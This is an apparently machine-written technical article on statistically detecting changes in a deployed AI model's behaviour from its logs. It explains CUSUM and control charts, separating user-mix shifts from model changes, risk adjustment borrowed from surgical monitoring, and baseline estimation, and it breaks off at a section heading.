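# Detecting Changes in a Deployed AI Model's Behaviour from Its Logs When the Users Keep Changing

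## How a change is detected in the logs of a deployed AI system

Companies that offer AI systems to the public keep running records, called telemetry, of what those systems do. These include how long the answers are, how often the model refuses a request, which tools it calls, and what grade an automatic checker gives its work. Operators watch telemetry for signs that the model has started to behave differently because somebody updated it or the software around it broke. They also watch for signs that people have begun to use the model for fraud, break-ins or something else the operator forbids.

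From the 1920s onwards, engineers developed statistical methods for detecting changes in a rate so that they could inspect factory output. These methods suit a machine that makes parts of constant quality when it is working properly. An AI service has no such constant state, because its users keep changing. Monday-morning users differ from Saturday-night users, and a product launch can bring in new users within hours. A rise in refusals may therefore mean that the model has become more cautious, or only that more people are asking the kind of question it always refused. Most of the difficulty in monitoring a deployed model is in telling these two explanations apart.

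Practice is still immature. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected the views of some 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies for the US standards institute NIST. They list the setting of baselines and thresholds as a gap in current practice, the detection of drift as a barrier, and telemetry as underused. (A baseline is the description of normal behaviour against which an operator compares new data.)

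### What an AI service records

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, part of an open standard for software monitoring data, lists the fields that a service can log for each exchange with a model: the messages in both directions, the number of tokens (word fragments) in each, the reason the model stopped writing, any tool calls with their arguments and results, the scores and labels an evaluator gave the answer, and an identifier for the conversation. One field records the model that the client requested, and another records the model that responded. The second is worth monitoring separately, because a client that requests "gpt-4" may get a particular dated version. Checking that field for a new date is about the easiest way to detect a change, but it works only if the provider gives the changed model a new name.

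Many services store less than this. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which define what to record for each model call, recommend token counts and stop reasons but make the text of prompts and answers opt-in, because it is likely to contain personal data. An operator who records only the recommended fields can plot answer length from the first day. Measuring the refusal rate takes more work because the standard has no separate field for refusals. The operator has to label the answers using a classifier or a second language model, then store the labels.

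User ratings come only from users who choose to give them. One participant in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that people ignore automatic pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. A fall in the average rating can therefore reflect a change in who responds rather than in the system's quality.

Scores from a grading model cover far more of the traffic, but a drop in them may come from a change in the grader rather than in the system being graded. *MOSS* (2026), a framework for monitoring search and recommendation systems in production, appends a record to a history file at every run and compares the run with baselines from two earlier windows. The record holds the mean and median score, the share of items scoring at or below an alert threshold, the number of items and the identity of the grading model. It includes the grader's identity because a provider can swap the model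 behind an enterprise service without notice. To estimate the effect of a swap, *MOSS* uses changes of comparable size in the prompt or response format. With OpenAI's o3 as grader, these changes moved the AUC (a measure of how well the scores separate good items from bad ones) by roughly 0.04, while GPT-5 and Gemini became materially worse at grading.

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats each completed interaction as a triple of prompt, response and subsequent feedback, and reduces it to one number so that the records can be monitored statistically. The number might be 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, a token count, or a grade. These numbers form a time series when put in time order, and an operator can average them by the hour or day.

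Averages vary even when nothing is wrong, and in simple cases it is easy to calculate by how much. Suppose a service handles 10,000 requests a day and refuses 2.6% of them on average. If the requests are independent, the daily refusal rate has a standard deviation of √(0.026 × 0.974 / 10,000), or about 0.16 percentage points, so a day at 2.7% is well within normal variation.

### Anomalies and change-points

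An anomaly is an observation, or a short run of observations, that is improbable under the baseline, whether or not a lasting change follows. For example, a filter that malfunctions for one hour and blocks a third of all requests produces an anomaly. A change-point is the time at which the process generating the data changes, such as the Tuesday when a new model version that refuses slightly more often is deployed. A change this small may well produce no single observation that looks unusual.

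*Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) distinguishes global outliers, which are extreme relative to the whole series, from contextual outliers, which are unusual only relative to neighbouring values, such as noon-level traffic at four in the morning. It also describes collective anomalies, which are stretches of individually ordinary values that form an unusual pattern. *Real Time Anomaly Detection And Categorisation* (2020) models a collective anomaly as a departure from the baseline followed by a return to it. A long collective anomaly therefore differs from a lasting change in that the series eventually returns to its baseline, so nobody can tell the two apart on the first day.

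The amount of data available from after a change depends on when the analysis takes place. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes sequential detection, which tries to catch a change in real time and as soon as possible, from offline detection, which finds and locates changes in a finished record. An engineer who writes up an incident a month later has data from before and after the change, while a live monitor has only past data and perhaps a few values from after the change.

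Retrospective analysis can mistake a brief anomaly for a lasting change. According to *A linear time method for the detection of point and collective anomalies* (2018), many change-point methods fit two change-points around a single outlier, one on each side. Run on a month of logs containing a one-hour glitch, such a method would report two changes of regime. The paper's remedy is to let the fitting procedure treat an isolated outlier as a brief increase in variance, with a lower penalty than for two change-points.

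### Mix shift and behaviour shift

Suppose the users of a service fall into groups, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let w_k(t) be group k's share of the traffic at time t, and let p_k(t) be the rate of interest within that group, for example the share of its requests that the model refuses. The overall rate is then

R(t) = Σ_k w_k(t) × p_k(t).

The shares w_k make up the user mix. A mix shift is a change in these shares while the model treats each kind of request as before. A behaviour shift is a change in the rates p_k that occurs because the model answers the same kind of request differently. The operator's dashboard usually shows R.

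The overall refusal rate, R, can rise because the mix of requests changed or because the model did, and no amount of data on R alone can distinguish the two. Suppose coding requests make up 80% of traffic and the model refuses 1% of them, while health questions make up the other 20% and it refuses 9%. R is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 9% = 2.6%. If R rises to 4.2%, health questions may have grown to 40% of traffic, since 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 9% = 4.2%. R would also reach 4.2% if the mix stayed the same and the model began refusing 3% of coding requests, since 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 9% = 4.2%.

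The two movements can also cancel. If refusals of health questions rise from 9% to 17% in the same week that their share of traffic halves to 10%, the overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 17% = 2.6%, exactly where it began. The change in R splits into three sums:

ΔR = Σ_k Δw_k × p_k + Σ_k w_k × Δp_k + Σ_k Δw_k × Δp_k,

where w_k and p_k without a Δ are the old values. Here the first sum, the effect of the mix alone, is −0.8 points. The second, the effect of behaviour alone, is +1.6 points, and the third, which exists only because both moved together, is −0.8. They add up to a flat line on the dashboard during a week in which the model nearly doubled its refusals of one kind of question.

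*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) makes a similar distinction between covariate shift, in which the patients change but the relation between their features and the correct diagnosis does not, and concept shift, in which that relation changes, for instance because of new clinical guidelines. Concept shift is an imperfect match for behaviour shift, because it changes the correct answer rather than the model's answer, and the model may stay the same. For cases where correct labels are missing, the paper describes a monitor that compares the distribution of a model's recent outputs with an earlier one. Because this monitor compares totals, a younger set of patients could trigger it even if the model had not changed.

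*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes that operators group logged interactions into classes of similar meaning, keep the distribution of responses as a reference, and measure how much later distributions differ from it. In the notation above, this attempts to track p_k directly. The method assumes that requests within a class are equivalent, which will rarely be quite true. If people who ask health questions start asking about overdoses instead of vitamins, refusals in that class will rise even if the model has not changed. This is because each p_k is a total over finer groups, so the same identity applies within each class.

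Operators often do not know which groups use their systems either. Participants told Rao and colleagues that they do not know whether their users are children, doctors or people caring for the elderly, and that it is hard to collect this information without identifying anyone.

### False alarms and delay

For now, we set the groups aside and consider a single series that is stable until something changes. A monitor can fail by raising an alarm when nothing has changed or by raising one late. The average run length (ARL) is the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed, and its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate. The detection delay is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm.

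Lowering a monitor's alarm threshold makes it detect changes sooner but also raise more false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, a shift too small to see in a plot. With the threshold at 2, the monitor detects the change after 60 more observations, or two months of daily data. With the threshold at 1, it would have detected the change sooner but would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

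Making false alarms rarer delays detection more when the change is small. The survey gives a lower bound on the delay of any monitor. For a long ARL, the bound is roughly the logarithm of the ARL divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the data look after the change. For normal data whose mean moves by δ standard deviations, that divergence equals δ²/2. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore raises the minimum delay by about ln 10 / 0.5, or 4.6 observations, when the shift is one standard deviation, and by about 460 observations when it is a tenth of a standard deviation.

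### The three-sigma chart and CUSUM

The oldest monitor in common use is the control chart that Walter Shewhart introduced at Bell Labs in the 1920s. Its three-sigma form raises an alarm when an observation lies more than three standard deviations (sigmas) from the baseline mean. If nothing has changed, a normally distributed observation falls outside these limits with probability 0.0027, so the average run length (ARL), the mean number of observations until an alarm, is 1/0.0027, or about 370. If the mean rises by one sigma, the upper limit is only two sigmas above it, so the probability of an alarm rises to 0.0228 and the ARL falls to about 44.

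The chart judges each observation alone and forgets it. A long row of values that are all a little high never adds up to an alarm. E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, dealt with this in 1954 in *Continuous Inspection Schemes*, which introduced the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It keeps a running total of deviations from the baseline:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − baseline − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h.

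Here x_t is the new observation, h is the limit, and k is a small allowance (unrelated to the k that numbered the user groups). While nothing has changed, the allowance lowers the total by k per step on average. The max keeps the total from falling below zero, because a negative total would hide a later rise. A second sum, with the signs of x_t and the baseline reversed, detects falls.

The choice of the allowance k can be justified with likelihoods. For normal data in units of sigma, the logarithm of the ratio of an observation z's likelihood under a mean of δ to its likelihood under a mean of 0 is δ × (z − δ/2). Because δ is constant, adding up these logarithms amounts to adding up z − δ/2, so k should be half the shift to be detected. Course notes by Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, give k = 0.5 as the common default, aimed at a shift of one sigma. After such a shift,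 the sum rises by 0.5 per observation on average, so it should take about ten observations to reach a limit of 5.

The online textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* contains an example small enough to check by hand. The baseline mean is 50 and sigma is 5. The first seven values are random draws from that distribution, and the rest are drawn from one with a mean of about 56.5, a shift of 1.3 sigmas. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the upper sum is as follows.

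| Observation | Value | Deviation in sigmas | Upper sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.208 | −1.958 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 56.211 | 1.242 | 0.742 |
| 3 | 51.236 | 0.247 | 0.489 |
| 4 | 60.686 | 2.137 | 2.126 |
| 5 | 45.230 | −0.954 | 0.673 |
| 6 | 49.849 | −0.030 | 0.142 |
| 7 | 52.491 | 0.498 | 0.141 |
| 8 (mean has risen) | 59.762 | 1.952 | 1.593 |
| 9 | 59.462 | 1.892 | 2.985 |
| 10 | 59.302 | 1.860 | 4.346 |
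| 11 | 55.679 | 1.136 | 4.982 |
| 12 | 57.155 | 1.431 | 5.913 |

At the first observation, 0 − 1.958 − 0.5 is negative, so the sum stays at zero. At the second, the sum becomes 0 + 1.242 − 0.5 = 0.742. At the eighth, the first after the shift, it is 0.141 + 1.952 − 0.5 = 1.593, and at the twelfth it passes 5. The three-sigma limits are 35 and 65, and no value comes near either limit.

The same table shows how someone could blame the wrong software release for an alarm. The change is usually estimated to have begun when the sum last left zero. Here that is observation 2, which is six observations too early, because an ordinary high value at observation 4 kept the sum from returning to zero.

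A single run is weak evidence, so the chapter also computes averages for independent normal data, using a software package that Knoth (2024) documents in *Statistical Process Control*. The CUSUM is two-sided, again with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The first row gives the ARL, and the other rows give the average number of observations until an alarm when the shift is present from the start.

| Shift in the mean | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM |
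|---|---|---|
| none | 370.40 | 465.44 |
| 0.5 sigma | 155.22 | 38.00 |
| 1 sigma | 43.89 | 10.38 |
| 2 sigmas | 6.30 | 4.01 |
| 3 sigmas | 2.00 | 2.57 |
| 4 sigmas | 1.19 | 2.01 |

CUSUM detects a one-sigma shift about four times as fast as the older three-sigma chart, and it raises fewer false alarms. In the example of 10,000 requests a day, one sigma is 0.16 percentage points, or 16 more refusals a day. CUSUM would detect that increase in about ten days, and the three-sigma chart in about six weeks. The three-sigma chart is slightly faster for shifts of three sigmas or more, so practitioners often run both.

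These are averages for one series. An operator who watches 200 independent slices of traffic once a day, each with an ARL of 465, should expect a false alarm every two or three days.

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, argues that detection delay is better measured from the actual change-point than by the average run length under a shift that was present from the start. For CUSUM, using the average run length does limited harm, because the sum starts at zero, where it has furthest to climb. Starting it at 2.5, halfway to the limit, cuts the average wait for a one-sigma shift from 10.38 to 6.35 and lowers the average run length without a shift only from 465 to 430. The textbook recommends this head start after a machine is repaired, and it would make equal sense in the days after a model release.

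Lorden proved in 1971 that, as false alarms become very rare, no monitor can have an appreciably shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM. George Moustakides later showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by that criterion. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) recounts both results.

### What the figures assume

These results assume conditions that were plausible in factories. The operator must know the baseline mean and standard deviation. If the true mean is half a standard deviation from the assumed one, the monitor reacts as it would to a real shift, and the table shows that the average time to an alarm drops from 465 observations to 38 even though nothing has changed. The figures also assume normally distributed data, though daily averages over thousands of requests come close to that.

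Observations must also be independent. Xie points out that interactions with a language model are not, because users adapt to earlier answers and each turn of a conversation depends on the turns before it. When related requests arrive together, the daily rate varies by more than the 0.16 points computed above, so limits based on that figure are too tight.

Finally, the distribution before the change must be constant. This is the monitor's null hypothesis, its definition of "no change". For a monitor of the overall rate, the null hypothesis is that R stays the same. When health questions grew from 20% to 40% of traffic in the example, R rose from 2.6% to 4.2%, a jump of ten sigmas. A three-sigma chart would raise an alarm on the first day, correctly rejecting this null hypothesis, although the model had not changed.

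## Why a fixed threshold fails when the users change

Many changes in the user mix recur every week, and a monitor of the overall rate raises the same false alarm each time. Suppose an AI service has work users and leisure users. The model refuses 1% of work requests and 3% of leisure requests, and nobody changes the model. On weekdays, work users send 70% of the traffic, so the overall refusal rate is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 3% = 1.6%. At weekends they send 40%, and the rate rises to 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 3% = 2.2%.

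At 100,000 requests a day, the standard error of a weekday's rate is √(0.016 × 0.984 / 100,000), or about 0.04 percentage points. The weekend rate is 0.6 points higher, which is about 15 standard errors. A three-sigma chart with a weekday baseline would raise an alarm every Saturday and Sunday.

More data makes this problem worse, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of requests while the gap stays at 0.6 points. The gap is just under 5 standard errors at 10,000 requests a day and about 48 at a million. This false alarm has little to do with chance, which a larger sample would average out. The overall rate really does rise on Saturday, and a larger sample only measures the rise more precisely.

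Raising the limit to prevent false alarms at weekends can hide real faults on weekdays. Suppose the new limit is three standard errors above the weekend rate, or about 2.34%, and a faulty update on Monday makes the model refuse 1.5% of work requests instead of 1%. The overall rate becomes 0.7 × 1.5% + 0.3 × 3% = 1.95%, which is lower than on an ordinary Saturday, so the change triggers no alarm. On a weekday, the refusal rate for work requests would have to more than double before the overall rate reached the new limit.

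The alarm would probably come on Saturday, when the fault raises the total to 2.4%. By then the fault would be five days old, and an engineer who relied on the alarm's date would look for something that happened on Friday night.

### How much real users vary

The invented weekend swing, from 30% leisure use to 60%, is about twice as large as the closest real figure. Anthropic (2026), in its Economic Index report for June, found that personal use of its assistant Claude rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. With the invented refusal rates, a move from 35% to 50% would raise the overall refusal rate from 1.7% to 2.0%, which is still an increase of about seven standard errors at 100,000 requests a day.

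The mix also changes with the time of day and the date. Recipe requests are 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, and requests for sleep advice peak around 5 a.m. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed about as high on April 15 and dropped sharply on April 16. An operator could fit a separate baseline to each weekday and season, as disease-surveillance agencies do, but would still have to add tax day manually.

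Use of Microsoft's Copilot assistant follows similar cycles. Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *It's About Time*, sampled 37.5 million Copilot conversations from January to September 2025, excluding business accounts. On desktop computers, "Work and Career" was the top topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., while on phones health was the top topic at every hour. Programming ranked above games on weekdays and below them at weekends. Some school subjects declined in the summer. Because these results are rankings, they show that the mix of topics changes but not by how much. A topic can rise several places on a tiny gain in share if the topics ranked just above it have similar shares.

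Some changes are trends that never reverse. Costa-Gomes and colleagues cite an OpenAI analysis in which the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year. In the invented service, the same rise in leisure use would raise the refusal rate from 2.06% to 2.46%, without a noticeable change on any single day.

Users and models can also change in the same week. The March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026) covers February 5 to 12, when the company released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, coursework had fallen from 19% of Claude.ai conversations to 12% since the previous report, while personal use had risen from 35% to 42%. A Super Bowl advertising campaign had brought in many first-time users, and students in several countries were on holiday. Anthropic could separate out part of the holiday effect by comparing countries.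 Coursework fell by 12 points where students were on break and by 5 points where they were not. But a difference in refusal rates before and after that week could have come from the new model, the change in users, or both.

Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, released a year of logs from a platform that runs thousands of models, covering 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users. Daily and weekly cycles persisted all year, but the mix of traffic changed. The number of models in use each day grew from fewer than 100 to a peak of more than 400. Inputs became longer and outputs shorter, so an operator tracking average answer length across the platform would have seen it fall. Customers switching models can cause part of such a fall, because coding models on this platform take in long prompts and return short answers, while reasoning models return long ones.

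Not every service has a daily cycle in request volume. In *FineServe*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.48 billion requests to a marketplace and found no pronounced daily pattern in the number of requests, which they attribute to the platform's global reach. The burstiness of the traffic did follow a daily cycle, however. The mix of requests can also change while the total stays steady, because morning work on one continent can replace evening leisure on another. The marketplace also regularly adds new models, and demand shifts rapidly with their quality and price.

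### Standardised rates

Demographers have long compared death rates between countries with old and young populations by asking what each country's rate would be if both had the same age structure. The same calculation works for refusals. The operator picks reference shares w*_k, keeps them fixed, and combines them with the rates measured within each group:

R*(t) = Σ_k w*_k × p_k(t).

This is the standardised rate. It changes only if the rates p_k change, so testing it replaces the null hypothesis "the overall rate is constant" with "the model treats each group as before". For conversations, Xie similarly suggests looking for a change in the distribution of a score given what came before it. The figures below are for the invented service, with the 70/30 weekday mix as the reference.

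| Day | Work refusals | Leisure refusals | Overall rate | Standardised rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday, normal | 1.0% | 3.0% | 1.60% | 1.60% |
| Weekend, normal | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.20% | 1.60% |
| Weekday, faulty update | 1.5% | 3.0% | 1.95% | 1.95% |
| Weekend, faulty update | 1.5% | 3.0% | 2.40% | 1.95% |

With the standardised rate, the weekend alarm disappears and the fault is clear on the first day. The variance of this rate is Σ_k w*_k² × p_k(1 − p_k)/n_k, where n_k is the number of requests from group k. On a weekday with 70,000 work requests and 30,000 leisure requests, the standard error is again about 0.04 points. The fault moves the rate by 0.35 points, or about 9 standard errors.

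The choice of reference shares strongly affects how easy a fault is to detect. If the operator had used the weekend mix of 40/60, the same fault on the same Monday would have moved the standardised rate by only 0.2 points. The standard error would also have been larger, at 0.06 points, because most of the weight would have gone to the smaller group. The shift would therefore have been 3.3 standard errors instead of 9.

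Monitoring work requests alone would have done better than either, at about 13 standard errors. It would also detect a case that the standardised rate misses, in which refusals rise in one group and fall in the other so that the weighted changes cancel. However, monitoring every group separately produces more false alarms.

### Where standardising fails

A new kind of user has no reference share. Suppose a product launch brings students to the invented service on a weekday. They make up 10% of the traffic, and the model has always refused 8% of requests like theirs. If the classifier puts them in the leisure group, that group's refusal rate rises to about 4.4% and the standardised rate rises to 2.0%, which causes a false alarm of about 10 standard errors. If the classifier leaves them out, there is no false alarm, but the monitoring misses 10% of the traffic.

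The mix of requests can also change within a group. Suppose leisure requests are split evenly between an easier kind, which the model refuses 1% of the time, and a harder kind, which it refuses 5% of the time. If the harder kind grows to 60% of leisure requests, the leisure refusal rate rises from 3% to 3.4% and the standardised rate rises by 0.12 percentage points. That is about three standard errors at 100,000 requests a day and more than nine at a million. Finer groups would help, but each would contain fewer refusals.

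The most dangerous mistake is to define the groups by something the model produced. Anthropic sorts conversations by their main output, such as a document, an explanation or a piece of code, to study the economic uses of Claude. The grouping makes sense for that purpose, but it would be useless for monitoring refusals, because a refused request for a document produces no document. Microsoft's labels pose a milder risk of the same kind. Their "No Topic" category consists mostly of single messages or short conversations, and a request that the model turns down at once may well end up there. The refusal rate for work would then look too low, because the refused requests would be missing from that group.

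It is safer to define groups by facts the model cannot influence, such as the type of account, the product or the text of the first request. Later requests are less safe because people rephrase what the model refused, and some of them leave. If the faulty update drives work users to a competitor, their departure correctly leaves the standardised rate unchanged, but the operator would surely want to know about it.

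### Surgeons with harder patients

Hospitals met this problem before AI companies did. A surgeon's death rate depends on the surgeon's skill and on how ill the patients were to begin with. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, built a CUSUM that allows for this. It dispenses with groups and uses a predicted risk of death, p_t, for each patient t. After each operation it adds a score to the running sum:

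S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + W_t), where W_t = y_t × ln Q − ln(1 − p_t + Q × p_t).

Here y_t is 1 if the patient died within 30 days and 0 otherwise. Q is the factor by which the odds of death must change for the monitor to be meant to detect it, for example 2 for a doubling. As in the ordinary CUSUM, the score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The ratio is the probability of the outcome if the odds of death were Q times the predicted odds, divided by its probability if the prediction were right.

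With Q = 2, the death of a patient whose predicted risk was 2.5% adds 0.67 to the sum, and survival subtracts 0.024. For a patient whose predicted risk was about 54%, death adds only 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43. In the invented AI service, the formula subtracts 0.010 for every work request the model answers and 0.030 for every leisure request it answers. The larger subtraction for leisure requests offsets the greater number of refusals at weekends.

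Steiner and colleagues tried the method on 6,994 heart operations from one British centre between 1992 and 1998. They used the first two years of data (2,218 operations and 143 deaths) to relate the risk of death to the Parsonnet score, a standard summary of a heart patient's condition. Predicted risks ranged from 2.5% to 86%. They then ran ordinary and risk-adjusted charts side by side on data from the following five years.

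Shortly before the end of 1994, a chart that did not adjust for patient risk signalled that an experienced surgeon was doing markedly worse than their peers. In March 1995, another unadjusted chart signalled that trainee surgeons were doing markedly better than theirs. Adjusting for risk removed both alarms, because the experienced surgeon had received higher-risk patients and the trainees lower-risk ones.

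The study also includes a surgical example of grouping by output. When a trainee's operation ran into serious difficulty, a senior surgeon took over and the hospital recorded the case under the senior surgeon's name. This makes trainees look better and their supervisors look worse, and no risk score taken before the operation can correct for it. An AI service would create the same bias if it passed difficult conversations to a larger model and logged them under that model.

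Whoever is being monitored must also have no influence over the risk score. The technical difficulty of a patient's coronary arteries matters, but the Parsonnet score leaves it out because surgeons judge it themselves. If it were included, a surgeon who rated every case as difficult would always appear to do better than predicted.

A simpler scheme adds up observed deaths minus expected deaths, which is easier to explain to a hospital board but slower to detect a change. With both monitors set to an average of 9,600 patients between false alarms, the likelihood score detected a doubling of the odds after 215 patients on average and the simpler scheme after 485. At this hospital, 9,600 patients meant one false alarm in about nine years. A service with 100,000 requests a day handles 9,600 in less than two and a half hours, so it would need a far higher limit.

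### Limits that follow the patients

Risk adjustment stops a higher-risk set of patients from pushing the sum upwards, but someone still has to choose a single limit h for a particular mix of patients. The two possible scores for a patient always differ by ln Q, but how often the sum takes the large upward step depends on the patient's risk. The sum therefore fluctuates differently for different mixes, so the same h produces a different average run length even when every prediction is right.

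*Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* (Wittenberg, 2022) describes how Tian and colleagues tested this on the British data with five patient mixes: all patients from the first two years, the lower and upper halves of the risk scores, and the patients of two individual surgeons. The average run length under a fixed limit varied considerably between such mixes. Wittenberg replaced these real mixes with a formula that can generate any number of mixes, and examined more than 100,000 scenarios. In some, a change in the mix almost doubled the expected number of false alarms.

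In *Dynamic Probability Control Limits for Risk-Adjusted Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts* (2015), Xiang Zhang and the statistician William Woodall replaced the fixed limit with one recomputed for every patient. Their method simulates many versions of the sum, assuming that the predicted risks are right. When a new patient arrives, it updates each simulated sum using that patient's risk and sets the limit so that a small chosen fraction α of the sums exceeds it. It then discards those sums and carries the rest forward. The chance of a false alarm at each patient, given none so far, therefore stays constant at α, and the average run length is 1/α for any sequence of patients, with no need to forecast the mix.

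The hospital study *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* adapts the limit more coarsely, to each hospital's volume and mix of cases. For an AI service with millions of requests, something in between seems practical, such as recalculating the limit every hour from the requests that arrived.

None of this protects against wrong predictions. If the risk model assigns overdose questions the same risk as vitamin questions, both the sum and its limits will be wrong whenever overdose questions become more common.

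### Fewer independent observations than requests

The standard errors above treat every request as independent. Suppose instead that a user sends m messages a day and that c is the correlation between the refusal outcomes of any two of them. The variance of the user's total is then m + m(m − 1)c times that of a single message, rather than m times. The variance of the daily rate therefore grows by the factor

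1 + (m − 1)c.

With 20 messages per user and c = 0.05, both invented values, the factor is 1.95. The 100,000 requests then give about as much information as 51,000 independent ones. The faulty update stands out by about 6 standard errors instead of 9, which is still a comfortable margin.

A few very heavy users can make the fault hard to detect. The logs that Nixon and colleagues released average about 53 requests per user per day, but most users send few and a small number send many, perhaps because they are automated applications. Most models get the majority of their traffic from relatively few users. Suppose that ten automated accounts send 5,000 requests each, again with c = 0.05, and that the other 50,000 requests are independent. The 100,000 requests then give about as much information as 800 independent ones. The standard error rises to about 0.45 points, which is larger than the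 effect of the fault.

The formula treats each day's users as a new random sample. If the same ten accounts send the same kind of request every day, the total will vary less from day to day than the formula predicts until one of them edits its prompt.

Successive days are also correlated, since a news story that brings in unusual questions on Tuesday usually lasts until Wednesday. If r is the correlation between neighbouring days, r² the correlation between days two apart, and so on, then the variance of a long average grows by the factor

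1 + 2r + 2r² + 2r³ + … = (1 + r)/(1 − r).

For r = 0.5 this is 3, so thirty days of data give only as much information as ten independent days. CUSUM is especially prone to false alarms, because it adds up runs of high values, and correlated data produce such runs even when the model hasn't changed.

### Baselines estimated from data

An operator has to estimate the baseline from past data, and the error in the estimate affects every later comparison. A small error has little effect on a three-sigma chart, but CUSUM adds the error to its running sum at every step.

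A baseline averaged over four independent days has a standard error of half a daily standard deviation, and an error of that size makes CUSUM's false alarms more than ten times as frequent. If neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.5, the operator needs about twelve days for the same precision. Collecting twelve weekend days for a separate weekend baseline would take six weeks, and the provider may well have released another model by then.

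For rare events, precision depends more on the number of events than on the number of records. In *Assessing the effect of estimation error on risk-adjusted CUSUM chart performance*, Jones and Steiner (2012) treated the British heart patients as the whole population and repeatedly sampled baseline data from them. For each sample, they fitted the risk model, set a limit meant to give an average of 1,000 patients between false alarms, and calculated the average it would actually give. With about 50 deaths in the baseline, the actual average ranged from 564 to 1,420. The spread fell with the square root of the sample size, so halving the spread required four times as many patients.

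Most of the error came from uncertainty about the overall death rate. The error remained high even under the assumption that all patients had the same risk, so an operator cannot avoid it by skipping risk adjustment. At a refusal rate of 1%, collecting 50 refusals takes about 5,000 requests. The invented service receives that many from work users in under two hours, but might need months to receive them from one small customer.

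Jones and Steiner suggest allowing for the error when setting the limit. The operator resamples the baseline data many times, finds the limit that each resample would require, and picks one that keeps the average run length at or above its target in 95% of them. The resulting limit is higher, so detection is slower. They also suggest updating the baseline after monitoring has begun, using only data from periods when nothing was wrong, but an operator rarely knows which periods those were. Steiner and colleagues had already objected to a scheme with a continually updated baseline because it can absorb the small, gradual changes that CUSUM is best at finding.

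### Limits carried over from another model

A new model has no past logs, so an operator may want to reuse the limits that worked for an old one. Şenol (2026) tested this reuse in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, using 100-turn conversations in which the user reports events, such as deliveries to a warehouse, and asks a question about the current state at every turn. A program computed the right answers, so accuracy was known throughout. Each model had 30 conversations. The questions became harder at scheduled turns in 18 of them and stayed equally difficult in the other 12.

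Şenol set the rules for a CUSUM on accuracy using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. In one version of the test, where the model received a correct summary of the current state instead of the earlier conversation, the monitor detected 6 of the 18 scheduled changes with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B.

These counts exaggerate how badly limits transfer between models. The monitor averaged accuracy over 20 turns and then discarded its first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although some of the changes came at turn 34. A later version without this restriction, again with limits set on GPT-4o-mini, found 14 of 18 changes for Llama and 15 of 18 for Gemma. But the limits that produced no false alarms in GPT-4o-mini's level conversations produced them in 3 of Llama's 12.

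In the other version of the test, the model saw the full conversation, including its own earlier answers. The models gave the right answer about 60% of the time in the first five turns, but only about 10% of the time from turn 21 onwards, even when the difficulty stayed level. Accuracy declined from turn 1, so a monitor had no stable reference period to compare with. It also declined in the conversations that were supposed to define normal behaviour, and in most configurations no accuracy threshold could keep false alarms to the intended 5%. The tested models are far from the strongest available, and better ones may stay accurate for longer, but any baseline taken from inside a conversation assumes that its early turns are sound.

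Part of the difficulty is that one conversation contains little data. For a monitor that averages the last 20 turns of m conversations, Şenol derives the smallest fall in accuracy, δ, that it can reliably detect:

δ ≥ (z_(1−α) σ_0 + z_β σ_1) / √(20m).

Here σ_0 and σ_1 are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong outcome before and after the change, and the z terms are normal quantiles for the false-alarm probability α and the detection probability β. Starting from an accuracy of 0.8, with α = 5% and β = 80%, the smallest detectable fall is 0.24 with one conversation, 0.10 with six and 0.05 with 18. These values are for a single check. The smallest detectable fall is larger for a monitor that checks at every turn, and larger still if turns are correlated. In simulations of the actual monitors, one conversation was enough to detect only falls of about 0.5, while the scheduled changes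 caused falls of 0.1 to 0.3.

Şenol therefore recommends pooling conversations. A CUSUM on groups of six detected all three kinds of scheduled change in both Llama and Gemma, but only two groups per model had no scheduled change, so there was almost no evidence about false alarms. In a deployed service, the pooled conversations come from different people and have reached different turns, so a change in the user mix can also change the pooled result. GPT-4o-mini answered 61% of questions correctly in the first five turns of the full-history test and 9% after turn 20. If turns after turn 20 grew from 10% to 20% of such traffic and the share from the first five turns shrank by the same amount, pooled accuracy would fall by about five percentage points without any change in the model.

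## Seasonal baselines in disease surveillance and at Meta

An operator who cannot sort requests into groups can still allow for weekends and holidays by predicting the overall rate from similar periods in the past. Health officials in England and Wales have used this method since the early 1990s to search laboratory reports for outbreaks of infectious disease, and Meta has used it since about 2017 to search its server records for software changes that waste computing power.

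### Comparable weeks

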